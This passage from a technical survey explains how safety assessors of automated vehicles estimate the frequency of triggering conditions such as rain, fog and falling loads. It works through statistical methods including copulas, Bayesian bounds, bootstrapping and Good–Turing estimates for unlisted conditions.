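The 2022 model assumes that an automated vehicle will meet the same hazards as the human drivers in the recordings. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components, makes a similar assumption about conditions such as rain. The paper argues that it may be reasonable to treat their frequency as independent of the vehicle's design and to take it from weather services, adjusting for where the vehicle will operate.

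This is plausible for a vehicle that drives in all weather. But many systems operate only under certain conditions. The traffic-jam system that BMW uses as an example does not activate in rain and asks the driver to take over if rain starts. Werling and colleagues note that monitoring for extreme weather makes it very unlikely that such weather coincides with another dangerous scenario during automated driving.

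A handover also changes which figure the assessor needs. If the vehicle that meets rain 0.12 times per hour, for 10 minutes at a time, needs 30 seconds to detect the rain and hand over to the driver, it drives itself in rain for only 3.6 seconds per hour, or 0.1% of the time instead of 2%. Its exposure now depends on the onset rate and the handover time, and no longer on how long the rain lasts. A handover this slow does not reduce exposure to glare that lasts 20 seconds, because the glare ends before the driver takes control. The 0.1% figure also holds only if the vehicle always detects the rain. If it misses one spell in ten, it drives through all 10 minutes of each missed spell, and its exposure roughly triples.

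Driving style also affects the probability. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a tree endangers the vehicle only if it falls into the gap between the vehicle and the car ahead. They estimate that this happens about six times per billion hours, a figure that depends on the gap the system keeps. A longer gap gives the vehicle more room to stop but also makes a tree more likely to fall into it. In the example of the partly blocked lane, they found that the vehicle's speed dominated the risk, so they limited how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Such a change alters the distribution of speeds in the scenario, so the distribution recorded beforehand no longer applies.

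Actual road use can therefore differ considerably from public statistics. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) recorded the circumstances of automated vehicles' crashes but had no data on the weather and road surfaces the companies' vehicles had encountered. Without these data, nobody can tell whether a given number of crashes in rain is high or low.

An assessor must take the same care when comparing the resulting risk with that of human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses a comparison based on 7.14 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo, and stresses that mileage alone does not make such a comparison valid. The geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain must also match. If a developer excludes rain from the domain, the vehicle faces fewer dangerous hours, but so do the human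 drivers it must now be compared with. Werling and colleagues point out that this can make the acceptance criterion stricter.

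## How can occurrence be estimated from data?

An assessor usually has to combine several sources of data to estimate how often an automated vehicle will meet a triggering condition, because no single source shows this. For fog, the sources might be a fleet's record of where and when it drove and a weather service's record of where and when there was fog. Most of the calculations are simple, but it is harder to decide what counts as fog and to recognise it in recordings from sensors that fog impairs.

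### Deciding what to count

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* sorts triggering conditions into five groups: environment, infrastructure, communication and other interference, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour. It argues that these conditions require new kinds of statistics, each with a unit, boundary values and a way of measuring the true state of the road. Existing crash data, weather records and road maintenance reports were collected for other purposes.

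How often heavy rain occurs depends on how it is defined. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann et al., 2022) compares two definitions. An American one sets the threshold at 7.6 mm in an hour or 0.76 mm in six minutes, while Germany's weather service sets it at 10 mm in an hour. If rain intensity followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm per hour, 2.2% of rainy time would exceed 7.6 mm per hour and 0.7% would exceed 10 mm per hour, so the choice of hourly threshold would change the frequency of heavy rain by a factor of 3.3. The six-minute rule also catches short showers that an hourly total would miss.

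Neither limit is based on a particular vehicle. Koopmann and colleagues note that if the limit is extremely low, "heavy rain" may not affect the vehicle at all. The simulation and the weight must also use the same definition of heavy rain. An assessor who simulates rain of 20 mm per hour but weights the result by the frequency of all rain above 7.6 mm per hour treats most of that rain as heavier than it is.

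Werling and colleagues avoid yes-or-no conditions where they can. They prefer the term "influence factor" to "triggering condition" because a factor such as rain can take many values. They run experiments to find out which factors matter before estimating how the values of those factors are distributed. In an example with artificial data, a team tests how far away a sensor detects a car that protrudes into the lane. The team varies four factors between a low and a high value: the car's offset, its angle, the test vehicle's speed, and rain (0 or 3 mm per hour).

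Changing one factor at a time, in 100 runs, shows an effect only for offset and speed. Testing all 16 combinations, in 96 runs, shows that the angle also has an effect. The first design did not show this effect because it varied the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect in the formula that generated the data. Rain has no effect in either design, so the team would not need to know its frequency for this sensor. But the rain tested, 3 mm per hour, is well below either definition of heavy rain, so the result would not justify leaving out heavy rain.

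### What each source can supply

| Source | What it can supply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customer fleet | many hours of real use, with speeds and positions | older sensors, few labels |
| Development fleet | data from the new sensors | few vehicles, on routes the developer chose |
| Naturalistic driving study | whole trips by ordinary drivers, often with video | limited regions and years |
| Weather and road archives | long records of rain, fog and frost | nothing about traffic |
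| Drone and roadside recordings | the movements of everyone at one place | selected sites; drones fly mostly in good weather |
| Crash databases | the circumstances of very many crashes | no uneventful driving |
| Expert judgement | a figure when there are no data | hard to check |

BMW needs data from both customer cars and development vehicles. Customer cars carry an earlier generation of sensors, so their recordings show how often a scenario occurs, and at what speeds, but not how well the new sensors would handle it. Development vehicles carry the new sensors but seldom meet rare scenarios. Werling and colleagues therefore describe re-enacting the partly blocked lane 1,000 times on a test track to estimate the sensors' failure probability. They draw the speeds and positions at random from a distribution fitted to customer data, so that the test encounters resemble real ones.

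In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers drive their own instrumented cars for months. The largest, SHRP 2, recorded more than 3,500 Americans over about 34 million miles between 2010 and 2013. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) combines SHRP 2 with ten years of national crash data. The most useful part of SHRP 2 for estimating occurrence is a set of about 32,000 randomly chosen stretches of driving, which analysts labelled from video. If 1% of these stretches show a condition, it takes up about 1% of driving time. The sample covers only driving above 5 mph, so it is a poor guide to traffic jams. A condition that takes up a ten-thousandth of driving time would appear in only about three stretches, too few to estimate its frequency precisely.

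Crash databases are much larger. The American ones cover about 32,000 fatal crashes a year and a sample of the roughly six million crashes that the police record. But a scenario's share of crash data differs from its share of driving, and it also varies with the severity of the crash. Ali and colleagues found that turns at intersections accounted for 27.3% of vehicles in police-recorded non-fatal crashes, but only 13.3% of vehicles in fatal ones.

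The same distortion affects triggering conditions. If a crash is $r$ times as likely in fog as in clear air, then

$$\frac{P(\text{fog})}{1-P(\text{fog})}=\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{P(\text{fog}\mid\text{crash})}{1-P(\text{fog}\mid\text{crash})}.$$

Suppose that 4% of crashes happen in fog and $r$ is 4. About 1% of driving then happens in fog. An assessor who used 4% as the weight would count the danger of fog twice, once in the weight and again in the simulated crash probability. The assessor can use the formula to correct for this only if they know $r$, and estimating $r$ usually requires knowing how much driving happens in fog, which is the figure they were looking for.

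The mileage needed to calculate a rate can be hard to find. To calculate crash rates, Ali and colleagues needed the mileage of passenger cars from model year 1997 onwards, but the official national figures could not be broken down that way. So they multiplied the number of registered vehicles of each age by the average annual mileage at that age. Neither of these sources contains the information needed to estimate mileage in fog.

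A drone above a junction records every road user, including those hidden from a car's own sensors. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recorded six junctions in four Chinese cities for 22.8 hours in total. The recordings contain 32,682 events in which two road users came within three seconds of colliding or of occupying the same spot. That is over 1,400 events per hour, compared with about 50 in recordings of German motorways by the same rough measure.

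Neither figure is the rate for a single vehicle, because a junction's rate depends on how many road users pass through it. The recordings contain about 53,000 road users, and each event involves two of them, so the average road user took part in about 1.2 events. A vehicle that crossed ten junctions an hour would have about 12 events per hour, if it behaved like the average road user and these junctions were typical. They may not be, since the researchers describe several as having narrow spaces, blocked views or frequent violations.

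Where there are no data, experts have to estimate occurrence. De Gelder and colleagues cite an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues in which experts' ratings of automotive hazards were unreliable. An expert can more easily defend an upper limit ("certainly less than one hour in a hundred") than a best estimate.

### From counts to frequencies

An assessor can estimate how often a discrete condition occurs by counting its cases in the recordings and dividing by the hours driven. De Gelder and colleagues find scenarios by tagging each stretch of data. A car is braking ahead when another vehicle has the tags "leading vehicle" and "braking" at the same time. In a cut-in, a vehicle changing lanes switches from "no leading vehicle" to "leading vehicle". They count a vehicle as slower if it drives at no more than 90% of the test car's speed. A limit of 95% would include more vehicles, and many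 of the additional encounters would be harmless.

If the recordings include fog, the assessor can calculate the share of encounters with a slower vehicle that took place in fog and use that share as the weight.

If they do not, the assessor can match a driving record with a weather archive. The steps are:

1. Divide the driving time into cells by place, month and hour of the day.
2. Calculate the share $w_k$ of driving time in each cell $k$.
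3. Look up how often the archive records fog in that cell.
4. Add up the products: $P(\text{fog})=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{fog}\mid k)$.

In an invented example, fog is present 10% of the time between midnight and 8 a.m. and 1% of the time otherwise, which averages 4% over the day. But if only a tenth of driving takes place before 8 a.m., the share of driving time in fog is $0.1\times10\%+0.9\times1\%=1.9\%$. Using the 4% from a climate table would overstate the frequency by a factor of about two. The same calculation can correct the rate of cut-ins for a vehicle that will use motorways more than the recorded drivers did.

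A weather archive records conditions at a station, which may be many kilometres from the road. It can miss a patch of fog in a valley, and it does not record spray from lorries, which can continue after the rain has stopped. The frequency of low sun is easier to estimate, because an assessor can calculate the sun's position for any place and time, compare it with the direction of the road, and use the archive only to check whether the sky was clear. How often a lens is dirty depends on the vehicle's own history and maintenance, so an assessor can estimate this only from fleet data.

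Matching by place and time also assumes that, within a cell, drivers behave the same in fog as in clear air. If people postpone trips when it is foggy, the true share is lower than 1.9%.

### Fitting a distribution to rain

To simulate a continuous condition such as rain, an assessor needs to know how often each intensity occurs. Most driving time has no rain, so no smooth curve can describe the whole record. The assessor can first estimate the probability of rain by counting how often it occurs, then fit a distribution to the intensity during rain.

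One way to estimate occurrence is maximum likelihood estimation, which involves choosing a family of distributions, such as the gamma, and finding the member under which the recorded values are most probable. Werling and colleagues use it for most of their factors, compare several families, and check how closely the fitted curve follows the data. They usually have so many samples that they ignore the uncertainty of the fit. That is reasonable for traffic speed but less so for heavy rain, because a curve can closely fit thousands of hours of light rain and still be badly wrong about the heaviest.

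The alternative is kernel density estimation, which averages small bell curves centred on the recorded values and doesn't require choosing a family of distributions. However, a bell curve centred on 0.2 mm per hour extends below zero, and rainfall can't be negative. De Gelder and colleagues had the same problem with speeds and distances. They set the density to zero outside the valid range and scaled up the rest to make the total probability one. Above the heaviest recorded rainfall, how quickly the estimate falls off depends on the width the assessor chose for the bell curves, so the data determine very little there.

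### Copulas and the partly blocked lane

Fitting each factor separately leaves out how the factors depend on each other. Counting every combination of four factors, each divided into ten ranges, would take 10,000 cells, most of them empty. A copula can describe the dependence with far fewer numbers. It is a distribution that describes only the dependence between variables, whatever their individual distributions.

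Werling and colleagues fit one to customer data on cars that partly block the vehicle's lane. The four variables are the intrusion depth, the intruder's offset, its angle and the speed of the approaching vehicle. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution to each variable on its own.
2. Replace every recorded value with the share of the fitted distribution that lies below it. In one of their examples, a value of 2.45 becomes 0.35, because about 35% of the distribution is lower. All variables are now on a scale from 0 to 1.
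3. Fit the copula to these converted values. They use a Gaussian copula, which has the dependence structure of a multivariate normal distribution and needs one correlation for each pair of variables, six in this case.
4. To generate an encounter for the simulation, draw four numbers from the copula and convert each one back to metres, degrees or metres per second.

The highest of the six correlations is 0.24, between intrusion depth and offset. The correlation between the intruder's angle and the vehicle's speed is −0.01.

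Treating two variables as independent when their correlation is only 0.24 underestimates how often both take high values. If they were independent, both would be among their highest 5% of values in 0.25% of encounters. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.24, this happens in about 0.6%. For the highest 1% of values, the joint probability is about four times what independence would give. The relative error is therefore largest for extreme combinations, which may be the ones that cause collisions.

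A Gaussian copula can understate how often extreme values occur together. Under this copula, unless two variables are perfectly correlated, the probability that one is extreme when the other is equally extreme falls as the values become more extreme. Rain and friction may behave differently. If every cloudburst leaves water standing on the road, their dependence is strongest in extreme rain, where it would weaken under the copula.

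The figures above apply only when the intruding vehicle is a car. Werling and colleagues repeat the whole procedure for trucks, because a truck's length can make it hard to track and colliding with one causes different injuries. In the same fleet data, 72% of the intruders are cars and 28% are trucks, so the simulation first draws the vehicle type with those probabilities and then uses the copula for that type. An assessor could treat fog the same way, by fitting encounters in fog and in clear air separately and weighting each fit by its share of encounters.

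The customer data do not include the intruder's mass, which affects the severity of injuries. Werling and colleagues take mass from another source, separately for cars and trucks, and assume that within each type it is independent of the other variables. The same method is useful for adding any variable that a fleet did not record, such as fog, which an assessor could take from a weather archive by place and hour. But the independence assumption is harder to accept for fog than for mass, because fog changes how people drive.

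### Multiplying environmental conditions

A triggering condition may be dangerous only in combination with others. De Gelder and colleagues discuss a method for such combinations that Kramer and colleagues published in 2020. The method comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles.

Kramer and colleagues start with a hazard and build a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. Along with the broken components found in ordinary fault trees, theirs include environmental conditions, which let an error pass from one part of the system to the next. In one scenario, fog impairs the lidar, a dark tunnel impairs the cameras, and a slower car cuts in from the left, outside the front radar's field of view.

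The analyst finds every smallest combination of conditions that is sufficient for the hazard. For each condition $c_i$, the analyst then needs two numbers: its probability $e_i$ per hour of driving, and an error rate $\mu_i$, which is the probability that the error spreads when the condition is present. For a hazard $H$ in a scenario $Z$ with $n$ such combinations $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$,

$$P(H\cap Z)\le P(Z)\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \prod_{c_i\in Z_j}\mu_i e_i.$$

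Suppose that fog has a probability of 0.02, the tunnel 0.05 and the cut-in 0.5, that this is the only combination, and that $P(Z)$ is one. If the error rates are unknown, Kramer and colleagues set them all to one, which gives a bound of 0.0005. If tests show error rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the bound falls to one in a million. The analyst can also work backwards from a target probability. To keep the probability below one in ten million, the product of the error rates must be at most 0.0002, or 0.0001 if fog turns out to be twice as common.

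The bound multiplies the conditions' probabilities, so it holds only if the conditions do not tend to occur together. Rain and slippery roads do, so their true joint probability could exceed the "upper bound". The bound also uses probabilities per hour, which do not measure how long a condition lasts. Glare that begins 3.6 times an hour is about 97% likely to occur at least once in an hour of driving, even if it is present only 2% of the time. Two conditions can both occur within an hour without overlapping, so hourly probabilities tend to overstate how often conditions coincide, though this error is on the cautious side.

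De Gelder and colleagues object that Kramer and colleagues' method doesn't explain how to estimate or specify its probabilities. The objection is largely fair. Kramer and colleagues tell the analyst to use data that represent the operational design domain or, failing that, upper limits from exposure catalogues or expert judgement. This makes the calculation possible without good data, but they don't explain how to estimate the probability of fog, for example, from a set of recordings. De Gelder and colleagues estimated the probabilities of scenarios such as cut-ins by counting them, but didn't do the same for the triggering conditions in their own study.

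### Learning a causal network

A Bayesian network can represent such dependencies, so probabilities need not be multiplied as if the conditions were independent. Adee and Gansch, with colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern, built one for the objects that a lidar system misses. Experts drew the graph. They judged that weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections. They also judged that reflections, occlusion (another object blocks the view) and truncation (part of the object is outside the sensor's view) make the system miss objects.

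The probabilities come from counting. If $M[u,x]$ is the number of recorded cases in which the causes have the values $u$ and the effect has the value $x$, the estimate is

$$P(x\mid u)=\frac{M[u,x]}{M[u]}.$$

If the data contain 400 heavily occluded objects without reflections, and the system missed 60 of them, the estimated probability of a miss under those conditions is 15%. For a variable without causes in the network, such as weather, the same formula gives the share of all recorded cases in which each value occurs. The network therefore contains the occurrence of each condition, but as a share of labelled objects, because each case is one object. Suppose that a car spends 10% of its time in dense traffic with 30 vehicles in view and 90% in light traffic with 5. Dense traffic then accounts for 40% of the objects. Reading this 40% as a share of driving time would overstate the time spent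 in dense traffic by a factor of four.

Adee and Gansch used the network to look for conditions that the experts had overlooked. They fitted it to 80% of the data and searched the rest for surprising scenes, meaning those to which the network assigned a low probability. Experts then examined the scenes with surprising misses. In 29 scenes they found no explanation and attributed the miss to chance, and in 33 they suggested a new condition, which was traffic density in 20 of them. Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of surprising scenes by about a quarter for missed objects and by half for occlusion, so the experts accepted it.

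The study also shows how quickly data become insufficient. The experts wanted to know whether the system misses more objects in towns, but only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from towns, and they called the result inconclusive. They also suspected that cars on a trailer cause misses, but could not test this because nobody had labelled such cars. Each added cause divides the data further. Traffic density, for example, has four levels, so including it makes the table for missed objects four times as long and leaves a quarter as many cases per row on average.

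Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, uses the causal graphs of Koopmann and colleagues to measure the effect of a condition. Simply comparing recordings with and without rain can be misleading. If it rains mostly on dark winter evenings, the comparison mixes the effect of rain with that of darkness. The remedy is to compare rainy and dry driving separately in darkness and in daylight, then average the two results:

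$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_v P(v)\,P(y\mid x,v).$$

Here $x$ is the rain, $v$ the light and $y$ the outcome, and $do(x)$ means that someone imposes the rain, as a simulator does. As in the network of Fei and colleagues, the result does not depend on how often the imposed condition occurs, but it still depends on how often it is dark.

According to Neurohr, this requires a test vehicle that measures every variable in the graph and recognises the relevant situation so that it can start recording. The test drives must also provide enough data to estimate every conditional probability. An assessor who needs to estimate only one effect can measure just the variables that could distort the estimate.

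Simulation makes data easy to obtain, and Neurohr reports a trial in CARLA. A car with a front camera approaches a T-junction, and a cyclist turns across its path, ignoring the right of way. The trial covers 900 combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather, and measures how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. Low light raised the required braking by 0.85 m/s², or 28%, compared with bright light. A blocked view raised it by 2.01 m/s², or 82%. Heavy rain had practically no effect, which Neurohr attributes to CARLA not implementing it.

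The result for rain shows only a limit of the simulator. The other effects depend on the trial's uniform sampling of combinations, which made 25 km/h as likely as 60 km/h. The averages would change if speeds were distributed as they are on a real street. The data also do not show how often parked cars block a driver's view, because the trial's settings determined that.

### Labels and blind sensors

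All these methods assume that the data show when a condition was present, but the data often don't. Li and colleagues point out that most datasets contain only trajectories and boxes around objects, without labels for possible triggers. Their own dataset adds labels for traffic violations, blocked views and narrow spaces. Adee and Gansch suggest partly automating the labelling, and ranking the conditions so that people label the most important first. Even careful labels contain mistakes. When Adee and Gansch's experts examined the surprising scenes, they named labelling errors as a possible cause in eight of them.

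For rare conditions, a few false alarms can outweigh all the real cases. Suppose that fog is present 1% of the time, and that an automatic labeller recognises 70% of it but also reports fog in 2% of clear driving. It reports fog $0.01\times70\%+0.99\times2\%\approx2.7\%$ of the time. The estimate is nearly three times too high, even though the labeller misses almost a third of the fog. If $q$ is the reported share, $s$ the share of real fog that the labeller recognises and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the corrected estimate is

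$$P(\text{fog})=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

With the right values this gives 1% again. But if the assessor assumes that $f$ is 2.5% instead of 2%, the result is 0.27%, and with 1.5% it is 1.7%. The assessor therefore has to know the false-alarm rate very accurately, which takes a large sample of clear driving checked by hand.

The errors are harder to correct when the condition also impairs the sensor used to count it. Suppose a fleet catches up with 1,000 slower cars, 50 of them in fog, and its cameras detect 98% of these cars in clear air but only 60% in fog. The recordings then contain 931 encounters in clear air and 30 in fog, so fog appears to account for 3.1% of encounters instead of 5%. Because the 20 missing fog encounters are those in which the camera failed, an assessor who relied on this camera alone would underestimate both how often the condition occurs and how dangerous it is.

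Assessors can reduce this bias by labelling with a source that the condition does not impair. Radar can detect the slower cars that a camera misses in fog, and a weather archive can show that there was fog. Labelling afterwards also helps, because if the camera first detects a car at 40 m, assessors can infer that it missed the same car at 100 m. If the developer keeps the raw sensor data, people can later search it for conditions that nobody had thought of when it was recorded. Werling and colleagues keep the raw data from their track experiments so that they can run new software on it.

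Data that a fleet saves only when something happens, such as hard braking, have the opposite bias. Like a crash database, they contain too many of the conditions that cause trouble. To estimate how common a condition is, the fleet must also save some driving at random, as the naturalistic study did with its 32,000 stretches. Without these random samples, an assessor cannot tell whether fog appears often in the data because it is common or because it is dangerous.

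## How well can the probability of a rare condition be known?

An assessor who has never recorded a condition can still calculate an upper limit on how often it occurs, and doubling the hours of recording halves that limit. But the limit holds only for driving like that in the recordings and for conditions that someone has thought to look for. In a risk estimate, the probability that the condition leads to harm can be at least as uncertain as the probability of the condition itself, because it often depends on the same few recordings.

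### Zero events in 2,000 hours

Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 hours of driving in which no load fell from a truck ahead. The simple estimate of the rate, $n/T$ for $n$ events in $T$ hours, is then zero. An assessor who used zero as the weight would remove falling loads from the risk estimate, however dangerous they are.

Werling and colleagues avoid this problem for component failures by using a Bayesian estimate, $(n+1)/T$, where $n$ is the number of events observed in $T$ hours. It starts from a flat prior, which treats every rate from zero upwards as equally plausible before seeing the data. The estimate is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. After 2,000 hours without an event, it is $1/2000$, or 0.0005 per hour.

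The third option is an upper bound. The formula for the length of a road test without any events, solved for the rate $\lambda$ at 95% confidence, gives

$$\lambda_{95}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T},$$

or 0.0015 per hour. If loads fell more often than that, a record this long would have had at least a 95% chance of containing one.

When at least one event has been observed, the bound is calculated from the chi-square distribution. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a report by the German reliability consultancy JHP on a project to validate automated driving, gives the formula for the mean time between events. The reciprocal of that time is the bound on the rate. The table applies all three methods to 2,000 hours.

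| Events | Plain estimate per hour | Bayesian estimate per hour | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0053 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0505 | 0.059 |

The choice of method determines the result when no events have been observed, but hardly matters when 100 have. If 5% of falling loads injure someone, the three estimates imply zero, 25 and 75 injuries per million hours. To show that falling loads cause no more than one injury in ten million hours, the assessor would need about 1.5 million hours without a falling load.

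The bound also depends on the confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a level and that its example uses 67%. At that level, 2,000 hours without an event would give an upper bound of about 0.00055 per hour, just over a third of the bound at 95%.

### What the estimates assume

Under the flat prior, the Bayesian calculation gives the same 95% bound as the formula above, but other priors give different bounds. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice when little is known in advance, puts more weight on rates near zero. It lowers the estimate to 0.00025 per hour and the bound to about 0.00096, so supporting the same claim would take 36% less driving. Betschinske and colleagues object that this prior gives low rates more weight without evidence, and conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify a shorter test.

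All these calculations also assume a Poisson process, in which events are independent and occur at a constant rate. Falling loads may come close to this, but weather does not. If 20 cars each drive 100 hours in the same city on the same days, a dust storm will reach either all of them or none. For dust storms, the 2,000 hours therefore provide little more information than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 0.03 per hour than to 0.0015.

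If the data consist of separate encounters instead of hours, the Bayesian estimate is $(n+1)/(N+2)$ for $n$ events in $N$ encounters. It assumes that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. For zero events in 1,000 encounters it gives 1/1002, or about 0.001. (In one example, Werling and colleagues print $1.0\times10^{-4}$ for this case, ten times too low, but a footnote elsewhere in their paper has the correct fraction.)

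Adding up such estimates can overstate the total rate. Suppose a checklist names 50 conditions and none of them occurred in the 2,000 hours. Giving each a rate of 0.0005 per hour makes the total 0.025 per hour, and a longer checklist would make it higher. But because none of the 50 conditions occurred, the 95% upper bound on their combined rate is 0.0015 per hour, provided that the assessor drew up the list before looking at the data.

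### How uncertainty reaches the risk estimate

If the errors in a condition's weight and its conditional harm probability are independent, and $r_w$ and $r_p$ are their standard errors as fractions of the estimates, the relative standard error $r$ of the resulting risk follows from

$$r^2=r_w^2+r_p^2+r_w^2\,r_p^2.$$

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the larger one contributes most of the total. For a count of $n$ independent events, the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt n$, so the factor estimated from fewer events usually has the larger error. Suppose a fleet recorded a condition four times, and 100 simulated runs ended in harm. The weight then has an error of 50%, the harm probability 10% and the risk 51%. Running sixteen times as many simulations would reduce the error in the risk only to 50%, whereas recording four times as much driving would reduce it to about 27%.

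When the weight and the harm probability are both poorly known, standard errors become misleading, and it is easier to express uncertainty as a multiple. If each could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, and the errors are independent on a logarithmic scale, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 26. If better tests narrow the harm probability to within a factor of 2, the product is still uncertain by a factor of about 11, and reducing that much further requires a better estimate of the weight.

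An error in a condition's weight changes the total risk in proportion to the condition's share of that total. In the earlier two-vehicle example, fog caused 95% of vehicle A's risk, so a 50% error in its weight would change the total by almost 50%. For vehicle B, where fog caused about 14%, the same error would change the total by about 7%.

### The TNO study of uncertainty

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) estimated three errors separately and traced almost all the uncertainty to the small number of recorded encounters. They estimated the error in the exposure from how much the number of encounters varied between recorded hours, and the error due to the limited number of simulations from the spread of the simulation results.

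The third error arises because the distribution of speeds and gaps comes from a limited number of recordings. The researchers estimated this error by bootstrapping. For the 1,300 recorded cases of a car braking ahead, they drew 1,300 at random with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and fitted a new distribution. They then reweighted the existing simulation results to match this distribution, instead of running new simulations, and calculated a new crash probability. They did this 1,000 times and measured how much the probability varied.

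The table gives the probability of a crash per encounter if no driver intervenes.

| Scenario class | Crash probability | Error from limited recordings | Error from limited simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 0.0073 | 0.0015 | 0.00013 |
| Cut-in | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 0.00009 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 0.0092 | 0.0051 | 0.00013 |

Uncertainty in the crash probability accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance of the risk, and uncertainty in the exposure accounts for most of the rest. The crash probability is uncertain because most crashes occur at extreme speeds and gaps, and the recordings contain few of these. After about 37 hours, the test car, driving at 27.9 m/s, approached a vehicle driving at 11.5 m/s, and this one encounter visibly raised the estimated risk.

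The estimated crash probability fell as the researchers used more of the data, probably because the fitting method spreads a small sample more widely and so produces too many extreme encounters. The bootstrapped standard errors measure random variation and do not correct for this bias. They also do not account for inaccurate measurements, simplified scenarios or recordings that do not match the operational design domain.

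The study's figures also provide a check on the Poisson assumption. If cars had braked ahead at a constant rate, the standard error of the exposure would have been about 0.57 encounters per hour, but the measured variation gave 1.2. The 63 hours of recordings therefore gave only as much precision as about 14 hours of Poisson data, so an assessor who applied the $3/T$ rule to such recordings could be far too confident.

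de Gelder and Op den Camp write that their framework makes it possible to claim, with 95% certainty, fewer than $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour. The case study is nowhere near such a claim. It estimates 0.15 crashes per hour from braking cars alone, though with a simplified controller and no driver intervening, and they say that a reliable estimate needs much more data.

Suppose that fog, as a triggering condition, had been present in 15 of the 291 encounters with a slower vehicle. Its weight would be about 5%, with a relative error of roughly 25%. The distribution of speeds and gaps in fog would depend on only those 15 encounters. The error in the crash probability was already 55% with all 291. If that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of encounters, it would exceed 200% with 15, and the probability of a crash in fog would be far less certain than the weight.

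The assessor could avoid this by using all 291 encounters and assuming that people keep the same speeds and gaps in fog as in clear air. The standard error would be much smaller, but the assumption is doubtful.

### Getting more from the same driving

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to validate residual risk with less road testing. They rated each by whether its benefit can be calculated, what threatens its validity, which steps are still missing, and how much developers must know about the system's internals to use it. They concede that the ratings are subjective. They consider several approaches promising, but none can fully replace field testing.

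One approach uses data from earlier vehicles as the prior. One objection is that even small software changes can make an older system's failure rate unrepresentative. This objection is weaker when estimating how often a condition occurs, since new software does not change how often loads fall from trucks. Suppose an earlier fleet met falling loads 3 times in 10,000 hours on similar roads. Together with the 2,000 new hours, this gives a Bayesian estimate of 4/12,000, or 0.00033 per hour, and a 95% bound of 0.00065, less than half the bound from the new data alone.

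Another approach, extreme value analysis, fits a special family of distributions to the most extreme recorded values and extrapolates beyond them. The review describes how Åsljung and colleagues used it to estimate collision rates from near misses. Their estimates agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than a standard test, but depended heavily on how they measured a near miss. An assessor could similarly use the heaviest showers on record to estimate how often cloudbursts occur. The method would not help with a falling load, which is not an extreme value of anything the fleet routinely measures.

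Sequential testing lets testers check the evidence after every event and continue the test, which the standard test forbids. But it is rarely shorter than the shortest possible standard test. The reviewers calculated that, at a 1% risk of approving a bad system, it could be shorter only if the developer accepted a more than 92% risk of failing a good one.

### Conditions that nobody has listed

A sum over known triggering conditions gives every unknown condition a weight of zero, but ISO 21448 also requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. Assessors cannot simulate conditions they have not identified, but the record of known conditions contains some information about how many remain unknown.

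The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) goes back to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives it in its simplest form. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once among $n$ observations, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is about

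$$\hat M_0=\frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

Removing one observation at random shows why. The probability that it was the only one of its type is $\Phi_1/n$, and if it was, its type would be new to someone who had seen only the rest.

Suppose a developer investigates 5,000 perception errors from 10,000 hours of driving and finds that 40 triggering conditions each caused exactly one. About 0.8% of future errors, or one error every 250 hours, will then come from conditions not yet on the list. The developer also has too little data on conditions seen once or twice to estimate their probability of harm. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from unseen cases to all cases seen fewer than a required number of times. If 25 conditions appeared twice and 18 three times, those seen at most twice, including the unseen ones, would account for about $(40+2\times25+3\times18)/5000$, or 2.9%, of future errors.

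In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) add one hypothetical scenario type to the known ones and simulate how many samples it takes to see every type at least once. If the hypothetical type has a probability of 0.001 and the known types are all more common, about 3,000 samples are enough in 95% of simulations, which agrees with the $3/T$ rule. In another example, 50,000 samples rule out any further type with a probability of 0.0001 or more at 99% confidence. Lowering that threshold to 0.00001 raises the number of samples to about 510,000. The number needed was almost the same whether the catalogue already had 15 types or 45.

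This result limits how common any single missing type can be, but not how common the missing types are together. Suppose 100 unknown types each have a probability of 0.00001. After 50,000 samples, about 39 will have appeared and 61 will still be missing. Each missing type is well below the limit of 0.0001, but their total probability is about 0.0006, six times the limit. The Good–Turing estimate would be close to this total, because about 30 of the 39 would have appeared exactly once, and 30/50,000 is 0.0006.

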